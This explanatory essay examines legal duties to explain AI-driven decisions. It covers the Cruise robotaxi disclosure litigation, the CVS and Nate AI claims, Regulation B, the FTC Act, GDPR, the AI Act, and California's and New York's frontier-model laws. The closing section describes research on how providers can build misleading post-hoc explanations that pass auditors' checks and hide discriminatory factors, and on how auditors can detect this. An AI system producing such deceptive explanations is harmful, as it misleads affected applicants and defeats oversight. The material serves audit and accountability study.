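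The investors' best evidence came from the same review. It recorded that Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, wanted to "see and authorize the final cut" of any video or statement for the media. It also concluded that after he and other executives learned of the dragging, they decided to stick to the account that omitted it. The review's more lenient conclusion was about regulators, so it does not contradict this evidence about the press.

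It is harder to reconcile with Cruise's admission later that year. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced that the company had accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors filed a charge but agreed not to pursue it if Cruise kept to certain terms. The admission is stronger evidence than an allegation, but no jury tested it.

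Prosecutors called the record false because of what it left out. A regulator that requires a full report can treat an omission from it as a falsehood. Under *Macquarie*, an investor suing over an omission must identify a statement that the omission makes misleading.

Cruise's fines and settlement totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company valued at about $30 billion in early 2021. NHTSA first fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). A three-year criminal agreement then added $500,000, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise also settled with California's utilities commission for $112,500 over allegations of a cover-up, according to Transport Topics. Prosecutors had credited Cruise for investigating itself promptly and offering to cooperate, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits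 to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

Losing its permits mattered more to Cruise. The DMV suspended them partly over the missing footage and partly because it had found that the cars posed an "unreasonable risk to public safety". Cruise soon paused its operations nationwide, recalled its whole fleet and lost its chief executive.

### What investors could sue over

People who had bought GM shares between February 2021 and November 2023 sued GM, Cruise and several executives under Rule 10b-5. They challenged what the executives had said about the technology before the crash as well as what Cruise said about the crash. On March 28, 2025, Kumar decided which claims could go ahead, taking the investors' allegations as true:

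| What the defendants had said | Ruling |
|---|---|
| The cars were "fully driverless" | Dismissed, because investors would not have understood this to rule out remote help |
| They ran with "the human out of the loop" | Plausibly false, but dismissed for too little evidence that the speaker knew |
| They had "Level 4" autonomy | Allowed against Cruise, Vogt and the chief operating officer, Wayne West |
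| They were safer than human drivers | Dismissed, because the investors gave no facts about human drivers |
| Cruise could run a commercial robotaxi service without more research | Allowed, because the defendants objected too late |
| The robotaxi stopped after hitting the pedestrian | Allowed against Cruise and Vogt |

The investors argued that "fully driverless" meant driving without any human input, and alleged that Cruise employed 1.5 workers per vehicle, who stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kumar held that a reasonable investor would have understood the phrase to mean that the car had no safety driver inside. GM executives had explained it that way, and Cruise's safety report and news articles had described the remote operators. California's regulations and the industry's technical standard also allowed for remote operators. The public record therefore limited what the words could imply,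 as the published testing plan did in *Apellis*, though a passenger who had seen only the words "fully driverless" might well not have expected remote workers to step in.

"Level 4" was easier to test because the Society of Automotive Engineers defines it in a published standard for automated driving. A Level 4 system must perform the entire driving task within the conditions it was designed for. When it cannot continue, it must bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The investors alleged that the cars met neither requirement, because remote operators had directed their maneuvers 2–4% of the time and the cars had often stalled in traffic until employees came to fetch them.

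The defendants answered that a car stopping in its lane was doing what the standard requires. The standard does permit that in some circumstances, so Kumar left the question for later. Both sides knew from a published definition what facts to look for, but they still had to argue about whether those facts met the definition.

As in *Newtyn*, the vaguer wording was safer for the company, but the technical phrase was more useful to a reader because someone could show that it was wrong.

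The claim about human drivers failed for a different reason. The investors had described erratic driving by Cruise's cars, but Kumar would not assume that people drive any better. Although the company had made the comparison, the investors had to show how well people drive to challenge it. Someone who doubts a company's claim that its model makes better decisions than people would face the same problem, usually without data on how well people decide.

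A court opinion can also omit the context of a number. When Cruise recalled its cars, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The opinion restates this as 82 to 820 collisions a day. That would require about 8.2 billion miles of driving a day, roughly the total for all American drivers. If each of Cruise's 950 cars drove 200 miles a day (an invented figure), the same rate would produce one such collision every 53 to 526 days.

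### Who knew, and what remains of the suit

For the "Level 4" claims, the evidence of scienter came largely from reports to executives. Vogt and West received monthly figures on how often remote operators intervened, and they handled or heard about the most serious safety assessments. The "Level 4" claims against Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, failed because the investors could not show that she had seen the facts that contradicted the phrase, although she chaired Cruise's board and received updates on its technology. The claims against Dan Ammann, Vogt's predecessor, over the phrase "the human out of the loop" failed for the same reason, even though the defendants did not dispute that humans were involved.

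The claims about the crash are the most similar to Bob's letter, because the robotaxi did stop before it moved again, whereas the "Level 4" statements were plainly false if the investors are right about the standard. Kumar called the crash statements "undisputedly misleading". Cruise and Vogt argued instead that they had not meant to deceive, that the statements had nothing to do with trading in GM's shares, and that the Forbes article had already revealed the truth. Kumar rejected all three arguments at this stage. Because nobody disputed that the omission misled people, she did not have to decide how much a company may leave out.

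According to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026), Kumar narrowed the case in February 2026 by dismissing the remaining claims against GM and its executives, because the statements about commercial readiness had come from people at Cruise. *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss, adds that the investors said at a hearing that they were suing each defendant only over that defendant's own statements.

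The investors then asked Kumar to let them represent everyone who bought the shares, according to the timeline in Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*. In early September, Cruise opposed the request, arguing that the lead investors had no standing to sue, according to Law360's *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit*. The rulings so far have settled which claims can proceed, not whether Cruise or Vogt committed securities fraud.

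### CVS and the missing cause

Investors suing CVS Health, the pharmacy company that owns the insurer Aetna, allege that its executives left out the role of AI when they explained its results. The investors say CVS used AI and prior authorization, which requires patients to get the insurer's approval before treatment, to deny claims improperly and cut costs. They say executives instead credited the results to causes such as "strong underlying performance".

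On August 27, 2026, Judge Margaret Garnett of the Southern District of New York dismissed part of the investors' suit against CVS and let the rest go ahead. The surviving claims include ones over "actionable half-truths" about the effects of CVS's AI use, according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*. BFA (2026), a law firm representing the investors, quotes Garnett as writing that prior authorization and AI programs "yielded a whopping $1.1 billion in savings", while the defendants named other specific factors as the "primary drivers" of their success.

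The complaint also challenged assurances that CVS used AI responsibly, followed Medicare's rules, and properly accounted for patients' use of care in its financial forecasts. The passage that BFA quotes concerns different statements, about what had produced the company's results.

Those statements resemble a feature attribution in words. CVS listed what it called the primary drivers of an outcome, and the investors say it left out one of the largest. Each listed cause may have contributed, but calling them the primary drivers implies that nothing more important is missing. The same argument would apply to a lender that reported its model's "main reasons" for refusing an application and omitted a feature with more influence than any of them. The argument would be weaker if the lender had described its list as a few examples.

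The investors' theory could hold even if CVS handled every claim correctly, because shareholders would want to know whether a saving of $1.1 billion could last. Improper denials would make the omission much more serious, since regulators might stop the practice. Neither the importance of the savings to shareholders nor any impropriety has been proved. The suit is now in discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence, according to Kessler Topaz's *CVS Health Corporation (NYSE: CVS) Securities Fraud Class Action*.

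The ruling concerned CVS's explanation of its profits to shareholders. A patient whose treatment Aetna refused could not learn from the ruling why it was refused or whether the letter she received was misleading.

### Claims about a model, and plain falsehoods

The suit against Upstart, an online lender that uses AI to predict whether borrowers will repay, is closer to a dispute about how a model behaves. Investors alleged that Upstart had overstated how well its model would adjust to changes in the economy, and in September 2023 a federal court in Ohio let part of their case proceed. The investors were challenging a general account of the model. A dispute over why one borrower was refused a loan would raise different questions, because the reasons given for a model's decisions can be accurate even if the model adapts badly to a recession.

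The criminal case against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, involves a simpler kind of deception. Nate was supposed to complete online purchases automatically. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with defrauding investors, alleging that he had advertised AI automation while workers overseas entered the orders by hand, and that the actual automation rate was effectively zero.

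Cruise and Nate both used human workers behind the scenes of products they promoted as automatic. Cruise's cars did drive without anyone at the wheel, so the court had to work out what else "fully driverless" implied. If the prosecutors are right about Nate, Saniger's claims were false on any reasonable reading. The prosecutors would need to prove that he knew this, but not that he had made an accurate statement misleading by leaving something out.

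In Delaware, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick granted partial summary judgment in a fraud case over claims about AI, deciding part of the dispute without a trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026). Falsely presenting AI as a working product to attract investment can amount to fraud, and a company cannot always excuse it as sales talk. Unlike the rulings in the Cruise and CVS cases, this one addresses the merits and not just whether the case can proceed, but it concerns false claims about capabilities rather than half-truths.

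### How common these suits are

The consulting firm Charles River Associates counted 9 AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 23 in 2024, 21 in 2025 and 7 in the first quarter of 2026 (CRA, 2026). There had been 14 in 2021, so the number has not risen steadily. About 44% of the cases involved information-technology companies.

Other counts are lower because there is no agreed definition of an AI-related suit. Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) gives 7 for 2023, 15 for 2024 and 14 for the first three quarters of 2025. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) counted 34 from 2023 to mid-2025. The totals are too small and the definitions too different to support a precise growth rate.

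Most of these suits concern business claims, such as whether a company had the technology it advertised or would earn what it predicted. A&O Shearman's *Southern District of New York Grants Motion to Dismiss Securities Class Action* describes a typical one. Investors alleged that a digital services company's main generative AI product was little more than another firm's chatbot with a new interface, and that the company had exaggerated its cost savings. The suit did not concern why the chatbot gave any particular answer. The court dismissed it because the investors had not adequately alleged that the statements were false or that the company had the required state of mind.

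## Legal duties to explain, and what each forbids

Outside securities law, most duties to explain a model can be enforced without proof that anyone meant to deceive. They differ in whether the explanation provider may stay silent and in how much an explanation may leave out.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

If Alice had applied to an American lender, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would have covered her. It forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, race, religion and several other characteristics, and Regulation B fills in the details. Lenders must give reasons for a refusal, which the Federal Reserve (1999) said helps some applicants fix their credit problems and may also help detect discrimination. Bob's letter helped with fixing credit problems but not with detecting discrimination.

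The duty to explain is in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the regulation that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now writes. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must either send its reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender can't just write that she missed the qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards. Telling Alice that her "overall profile" fell short might be safe under *Newtyn*, but it would break this rule.

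The CFPB's official *Comment for 1002.9* requires a lender's stated reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered or scored. It also forbids a lender that uses a scoring system to leave out a principal reason. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is specific enough. The comment does not require a specific number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

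A lender can therefore lawfully send a short list, and it has some choice over what goes on it. The comments describe two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a scorecard. Both find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average, but one uses the average of people who just passed and the other uses the average of all applicants. In this invented example, the passing score is 165 and the applicant gets 100:

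| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Shortfall against those who just passed | Shortfall against all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 40 | 38 | 20 | 18 |
| Income | 30 | 45 | 50 | 15 | 20 |
| Debt | 25 | 37 | 37 | 12 | 12 |
| Area | 15 | 26 | 24 | 11 | 9 |
| Time in job | 10 | 18 | 24 | 8 | 14 |

If the lender's letter lists four reasons, it will include area if the lender compares her with people who just passed, but time in job instead if the lender compares her with all applicants. A lender in the segregated town, where area reveals ethnicity, might well prefer the comparison with all applicants. Both letters would probably comply. The ban on leaving out a principal reason does little to prevent this, because the lender's method determines which reasons count as principal.

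Comparing an applicant with the average can even hide a decisive factor. Suppose a scorecard illegally gives men 20 points and women none, and 90% of applicants are women. The average is 2 points, so a woman falls only 2 points below average on gender. Gender would rarely appear in a list of four reasons, even if 20 more points would have got her the loan. A court might still call gender a principal reason, but only after someone showed it the scorecard.

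Bob's letter is an easier case. Alice would have got the loan if her application had listed her as male, so he could hardly deny that gender was a principal reason. Leaving gender out of the letter would break Regulation B whether or not he meant to mislead her. The regulation excuses clerical, mechanical and electronic errors that happen despite reasonable precautions, but deliberately excluding gender from the explanation software is not such an error.

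A short list of reasons misleads if it omits one more important than those it includes. It can also mislead if the omitted reason contributed few points to the score but knowing it would have changed what the applicant did next. Area ranked only fourth or fifth in the example, but an applicant who learned that it was a proxy for ethnicity might have contacted a lawyer. Regulation B ranks reasons by how much they affected the decision rather than how much they matter to the applicant.

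### What remains of the guidance on AI

The CFPB published two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. In 2022, it rejected the excuse that a model was too complex to explain, and warned lenders that they must be able to validate explanations produced after the fact. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms if the listed reasons did not accurately describe their actual reasons. Two lawyers, Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), objected in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that this conflicted with existing law and created uncertainty.

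The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau said it wants to issue guidance only where that reduces the burden on companies, and that it is cutting its enforcement to what statutes require. The notice contains no criticism of what the circulars required. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026.

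The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the withdrawal did not change the Act, Regulation B or the official comments. A lender that uses AI therefore still has to give accurate and specific reasons. The CFPB is less likely to take action against a lender that doesn't, but other federal agencies also enforce the law. Applicants can also sue, and the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) gives them five years to do so.

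The CFPB has since made discrimination harder to challenge. Its new rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. The most important ends liability for disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than others without intent to discriminate. The lender in the segregated town could now argue that the Act allows it to refuse everyone from one area unless it chose that criterion because of ethnicity.

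According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. An honest letter from Bob would be such evidence, which gives a lender like him more reason to leave gender out. On October 29, 2026, two organisations sued to overturn the changes to Regulation B. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent the plaintiffs.

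### The FTC's test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a broader ban on deceptive practices, in section 5 of the FTC Act. The ban covers most companies, including lenders that are not banks. It doesn't oblige anyone to explain a decision, but it applies to what a company chooses to tell consumers. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

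- It involves a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
- It would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The misleading point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does about a product.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. It judges the net impression, so a company can be liable even if every sentence is true. If reasonable readers could take a statement in two ways and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. A reader test like the one described for Bob's letter would be good evidence.

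Bob would have a harder time under this test than under the securities rule. He could not easily defend himself by pointing to an explanation specification on his website, because the FTC has long held that accurate details elsewhere might not correct a misleading main message. His best argument would be that the letter wasn't material, since a refused applicant isn't buying anything. The FTC could answer that the letter affected whether Alice contested the refusal, applied elsewhere or waited two years.

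The FTC's ban on deception does not cover every failure to disclose. In *International Harvester* (1984), a company had failed to warn farmers adequately that hot fuel could spray out of its tractors when they loosened the fuel cap. The FTC treated this as a pure omission and held that it was not deceptive, because companies cannot correct every false belief consumers might already have. But it found the omission unfair, which is a separate violation that requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The FTC thus distinguishes half-truths from silence, as the Supreme Court did in *Macquarie*, but it can still act against silence that is unfair.

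The weak point of the FTC Act is enforcement. Consumers can't sue under it, although many state laws with similar wording let them. The FTC can order a company to stop and can seek penalties if the company disobeys, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away the power the agency had most often used to get money back for consumers.

### The European right to a meaningful explanation

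In Europe, Alice could rely on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision that significantly affects them. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. On February 27, 2025, the court explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) what the information must contain.

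A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so sending her the algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough.

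The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual explanation, like the one in Bob's letter. A provider could read the judgment as permission to give whichever true counterfactual it prefers.

The rest of the judgment weighs against allowing a selective counterfactual. According to the Court, the right to an explanation exists so that people can express their views on an automated decision and contest it. An explanation that hides the best ground for contesting the decision defeats that purpose. And if Bob's model counts gender against women, that is one of the principles it actually applied. But the case did not involve cherry-picking, so the Court did not have to decide whether a true but selective counterfactual breaks the law.

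Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally let companies refuse access on that ground. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This procedure could expose a half-truth even if Alice never sees the model, because someone outside Bob's control could compare his letter with it.

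Data protection authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating this right. They have to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, but not that it meant to deceive anyone.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

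Unlike the GDPR right, this one does not require an automated decision, so it can help an applicant when a human made the decision with a model's advice. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The phrase "main elements" leaves room to choose what to include, much as "principal reasons" does in Regulation B. The Article does not expressly mention misleading explanations.

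The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal would delay parts of Chapter III, which contains those rules and the test for whether a system is high-risk. Article 86, in Chapter IX, would keep its original date. But if that test does not apply until 2027, a lender could argue that no system yet falls under Article 86.

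The Act is stricter about what companies tell regulators. It sets fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving authorities "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a request. The word "incomplete" covers even omissions that mislead nobody. Article 86 is not on the Act's list of violations with fixed maximum fines, so penalties for a bad explanation depend on national rules.

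### What frontier developers must tell the public

California and New York have passed laws about the most powerful AI models. These laws cover what a company says about the dangers of its own model, not the reasons for a decision about one person.

California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers frontier developers, which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts extra duties on large ones with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new model, summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

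The law also forbids any frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models". The ban also covers statements about how the developer manages that risk and, for large developers, whether it follows its own framework. Since the law lists "misleading" separately from "false", it almost certainly covers half-truths.

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98% of requests for help with a biological weapon, but omits that the figure fell to 60% when testers reworded the requests. The report would be true but misleading about a catastrophic risk. The developer could escape liability only if the statement was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Executives who had never seen the lower figure might have acted in good faith, but they would also have to show that it was reasonable not to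 have looked for it. That is close to a negligence standard, and much stricter than Rule 10b-5(b)'s scienter requirement.

Three limits narrow the ban:

- Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A misleading statement about bias in lending falls outside it.
- The developer writes the framework that determines which assessments it has to summarize. It may be able to stay silent about other tests, provided that the silence doesn't make a published statement misleading.
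- A California Legislature analysis notes that lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only large developers have to pay it.

SB 53 handles secrecy better than most disclosure laws. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The developer therefore has to withhold information openly, which Grice called opting out. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

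A commenter on *What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does* argued that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. The objection is fair for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary, but weaker for the assessments, because a large developer that leaves out a required summary breaks the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires similar public documents and confidential risk summaries, according to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (California allows 15 days), or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the Act, these submissions to the state must not be materially false or misleading.

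The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, forbade developers to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in their documents. This wording covered omissions explicitly but required proof of knowledge. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely. The state's attorney general can seek penalties in court, which the governor's office put at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

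Pao and colleagues, who advise companies, expect investors and regulators to compare these documents with a company's other public statements, as the court did with Cruise. With the ruling on "Level 4" in mind, they suggest that plain, nontechnical language is safer for public statements. The confidential summaries are less useful for such comparisons because California exempts them from its public records law, so outsiders would usually need a lawsuit or an official investigation to see them.

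### Federal efforts to displace the state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. He also directed the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. That theory fits SB 53 and RAISE poorly, because they regulate developers' disclosures rather than their models' outputs.

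An executive order can't repeal a state law, so only an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling could displace either one. Developers can also argue that forced disclosure violates their freedom of speech. The AI company xAI is challenging another California law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. Pao and colleagues report that a federal judge refused to block that law in March 2026, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality, and that xAI appealed.

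### The duties compared

All six laws can reach an outright falsehood. They differ in how they treat half-truths and silence:

| Law | Who must explain what to whom | Half-truths | Silence | State of mind | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | Lenders: principal reasons, to refused applicants | Forbidden if a principal reason is missing | Allowed until the applicant asks, if the lender tells her she can | Irrelevant, except for clerical and similar errors | Federal agencies; applicants |
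| FTC Act, section 5 (US) | No duty to explain; covers what companies tell consumers | Forbidden if material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Usually not deceptive, but can be unfair | Irrelevant | FTC |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) (EU) | Organisations making automated decisions: the logic involved, to the people affected | Probably a breach, but *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* did not decide this | Forbidden once the person asks | Intent or negligence, for fines | Data protection authorities; courts |
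| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Users of certain high-risk systems: the system's role and the decision's main elements, to the people affected | Not mentioned, but hard to square with "clear and meaningful" | Forbidden once the person asks | Depends on national rules | National authorities |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers: catastrophic risks and how they manage them, to the public and the state | Forbidden on those subjects | Forbidden for required documents | Good faith excuses a misleading statement only if it was also reasonable | State attorney general |
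| RAISE Act (New York, from January 1, 2027) | Frontier developers: similar documents, to the public and the state | Forbidden in submissions to the state | Forbidden for required documents | Probably similar to California | State attorney general |

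## What an auditor can check at each level of access

To enforce any of these duties, someone first has to show that an explanation left something out, and how much they can show depends on their access. Alice has one letter, a consumer group might collect several hundred, and a regulator might obtain the lender's code or its internal messages.

### One explanation

A person with a single explanation can check whether it describes her case correctly and whether it fits the decision she got. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved in *The Bouncer Problem* that these checks cannot expose a hidden factor. They compare a remote service, such as a lender's website, to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin color but gives them a different reason.

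A provider can automate the bouncer's trick. It makes the decision with a discriminatory model, then builds a second model that doesn't use the forbidden features but gives the same answer for this one person, and explains the second model. Such a model is easy to find, because half of all possible yes-or-no models that don't use those features give the required answer. If the original is a decision tree, the provider can cut out the branches that test a forbidden feature. In one example, the club tells a 62-year-old that it refused him for wearing a disguise, but it would have admitted a 49-year-old in the same disguise.

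The bouncer's reason is poor because a disguise alone doesn't keep anyone out. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, showed that a provider can usually find a reason that survives a check against public records. They took data on 6,172 Florida defendants, treated 4,937 of them as past cases that anyone could look up, and required the provider to justify its risk ratings of the other 1,235.

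Each justification named up to three facts about the defendant's charges or criminal record. It stated that people who shared those facts had reoffended significantly more often, or less often, than defendants in general. The provider could search every combination of facts for one that supported its decision. The defendant saw only one statistical test. She could confirm its result, but she didn't know how many other tests the provider had tried.

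One of the simulated systems rated defendants by race alone. The provider could justify 88% of that system's decisions this way, and 83% of those of a system that rated defendants at random. In more than 68% of cases, the records supported a justification for either rating.

### Many explanations

Contradictions appear when people compare their explanations. A fact that supposedly made one defendant high-risk may also apply to another whom the system rated low-risk. To measure this, Zhou and Joachims took each justification, found everyone it described, and calculated the share who had received the same rating. The average of these shares is called sufficiency.

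| System | Decisions the provider could justify | Sufficiency | Sufficiency if justifications may mention race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial risk tool | 91.6% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Sorts by race | 88.3% | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Always predicts correctly | 91.7% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random | 83.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The system that sorted by race scored only slightly below the one that was always right. Most of the contradictions therefore came from keeping the justifications short. Zhou and Joachims found no natural threshold score below which an auditor could infer malice.

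The last column is more useful. Here the auditor ignores the provider's justifications and writes her own, which may mention race. The score for the racist system rises by 0.31, and no other score rises by more than 0.02. She needs only the decisions and independent records about the defendants. Zhou and Joachims still call the result ambiguous, because the scores rose for all four systems. They also tested an extreme case, and a lender that gave gender a small weight would produce a much smaller increase.

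An auditor might instead check whether the explanations match the provider's decisions at all. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg calculated how many cases this takes in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024). They treat an explanation as a simple rule plus a region of similar people it should apply to. If a lender's rule covers 5% of applicants, a group with 1,000 letters has about 50 cases to test it on. But if the rule specifies 20 independent yes-or-no characteristics, each shared by half of all applicants, it covers about one applicant in a million.

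The number of cases an auditor needs provably grows roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the region an explanation covers. In one mathematical example with $d$ features, a linear explanation either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. With 14 features, that is at most one person in 1.6 million. The problem is less severe for simple rules about a few columns of data. The proofs don't cover Shapley values, which have no obvious region.

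If the explanations pass, the auditor has shown only that they are consistent with the decisions. In the segregated town, a rule about area would pass every time, even if the model used ethnicity. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that auditors need more access to the model.

### Questions put to the model

With query access, an auditor can submit invented applications and see the decisions. If two applications match on every feature the model may lawfully use but get different decisions, that proves the model uses a forbidden feature. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair and proved that every model that uses a forbidden feature has at least one. Campaigners already test nightclubs in a similar way, by sending people who differ only in skin color.

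An auditor may need many attempts to find two profiles that differ only in forbidden features but get different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German credit records and treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. Giving one customer another real customer's values for all four reversed 4.25% of decisions. Changing only sex and marital status reversed 0.27%. Giving a single feature random values reversed 8.09%, but a provider might recognize such odd profiles as tests, and it could also limit how many queries anyone may send.

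If each pair has a probability $p$ of exposing the model, the probability that $n$ independent pairs all fail to do so is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Le Merrer and Trédan state that 99% confidence requires 160 pairs if the auditor changes all four features, and 2,555 if she changes only sex and marital status. Those figures give 99.9% confidence. For 99%, she needs 107 and 1,704. Both calculations assume she knows $p$. If the model relies on gender less often than she supposes, the same number of clean results gives her less confidence.

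An auditor with only query access can't expose a proxy, because if the model uses area, changing the ethnicity entry in the segregated town doesn't change the output. The auditor also depends on the provider answering queries with the same model it uses for customers.

The auditor can use data she gathers herself to check whether the system she is querying is the one that made past decisions. Suppose 200 past applicants give her their applications and the decisions they received. She submits the same applications, and 12 of the answers differ from the original decisions. The system she is querying therefore did not produce those 12 decisions. There may be an innocent reason, such as an update, but the provider has to supply it. She should not reveal which applications she already has the answers to, because a dishonest provider could answer those correctly and change the rest. *Robust ML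 Auditing using Prior Knowledge* recommends keeping such data private for this reason.

### Whether to audit the explanations at all

An auditor with this much access may not need explanations. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that she should test the decisions directly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

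1. When a refused applicant may challenge a decision, the provider has an interest in making it incontestable.
2. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. The provider can influence the explanation through its choice of method, settings, reference data and even the exact shape of the model.
3. It can therefore pick an explanation that suits it without doing anything an outsider could detect.
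4. At best, an examiner can test whether the explanation is consistent with the decisions. More typically, if she can run that test, she can look for discrimination in the decisions themselves, and the explanation becomes redundant.

Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations help when everyone has the same goal, as when engineers debug a model. If society is unwilling to leave a provider any discretion, they think it should forbid black-box models for that use and require models that people can read.

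One reply is that explanations reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. *XAudit* (2022) reports a considerable reduction on average, although the theoretical worst cases were discouraging. But the paper leaves incorrect explanations as an open problem, so the result doesn't help much against a provider that wants to deceive. Another reply, from *ExpProof*, is to make the provider prove that it calculated the explanation correctly.

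A stronger objection is that an outcome audit measures differences between groups and doesn't explain individual decisions. If a lender approves 70% of men and 50% of women, an auditor can find the gap without reading a letter. But she can't tell Alice whether gender decided her case, and the gap might have a lawful cause. Publishing the approval rates doesn't remove Alice's right to an explanation. Companies can manipulate outcome audits too, by selecting the sample they hand over or changing the model afterwards.

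The two kinds of audit work better together. Suppose an auditor switches the gender entry on 1,000 refused applications from women, and 120 of the decisions reverse. She then reads the 120 refusal letters. If none mentions gender, she has found 120 explanations that omit a fact the decision depended on, without needing to know how the lender chooses what to write. Bordt and colleagues are right that the letters would not have revealed the discrimination, but she had to read them to show that the lender had misled applicants about it.

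### Rerunning the full procedure

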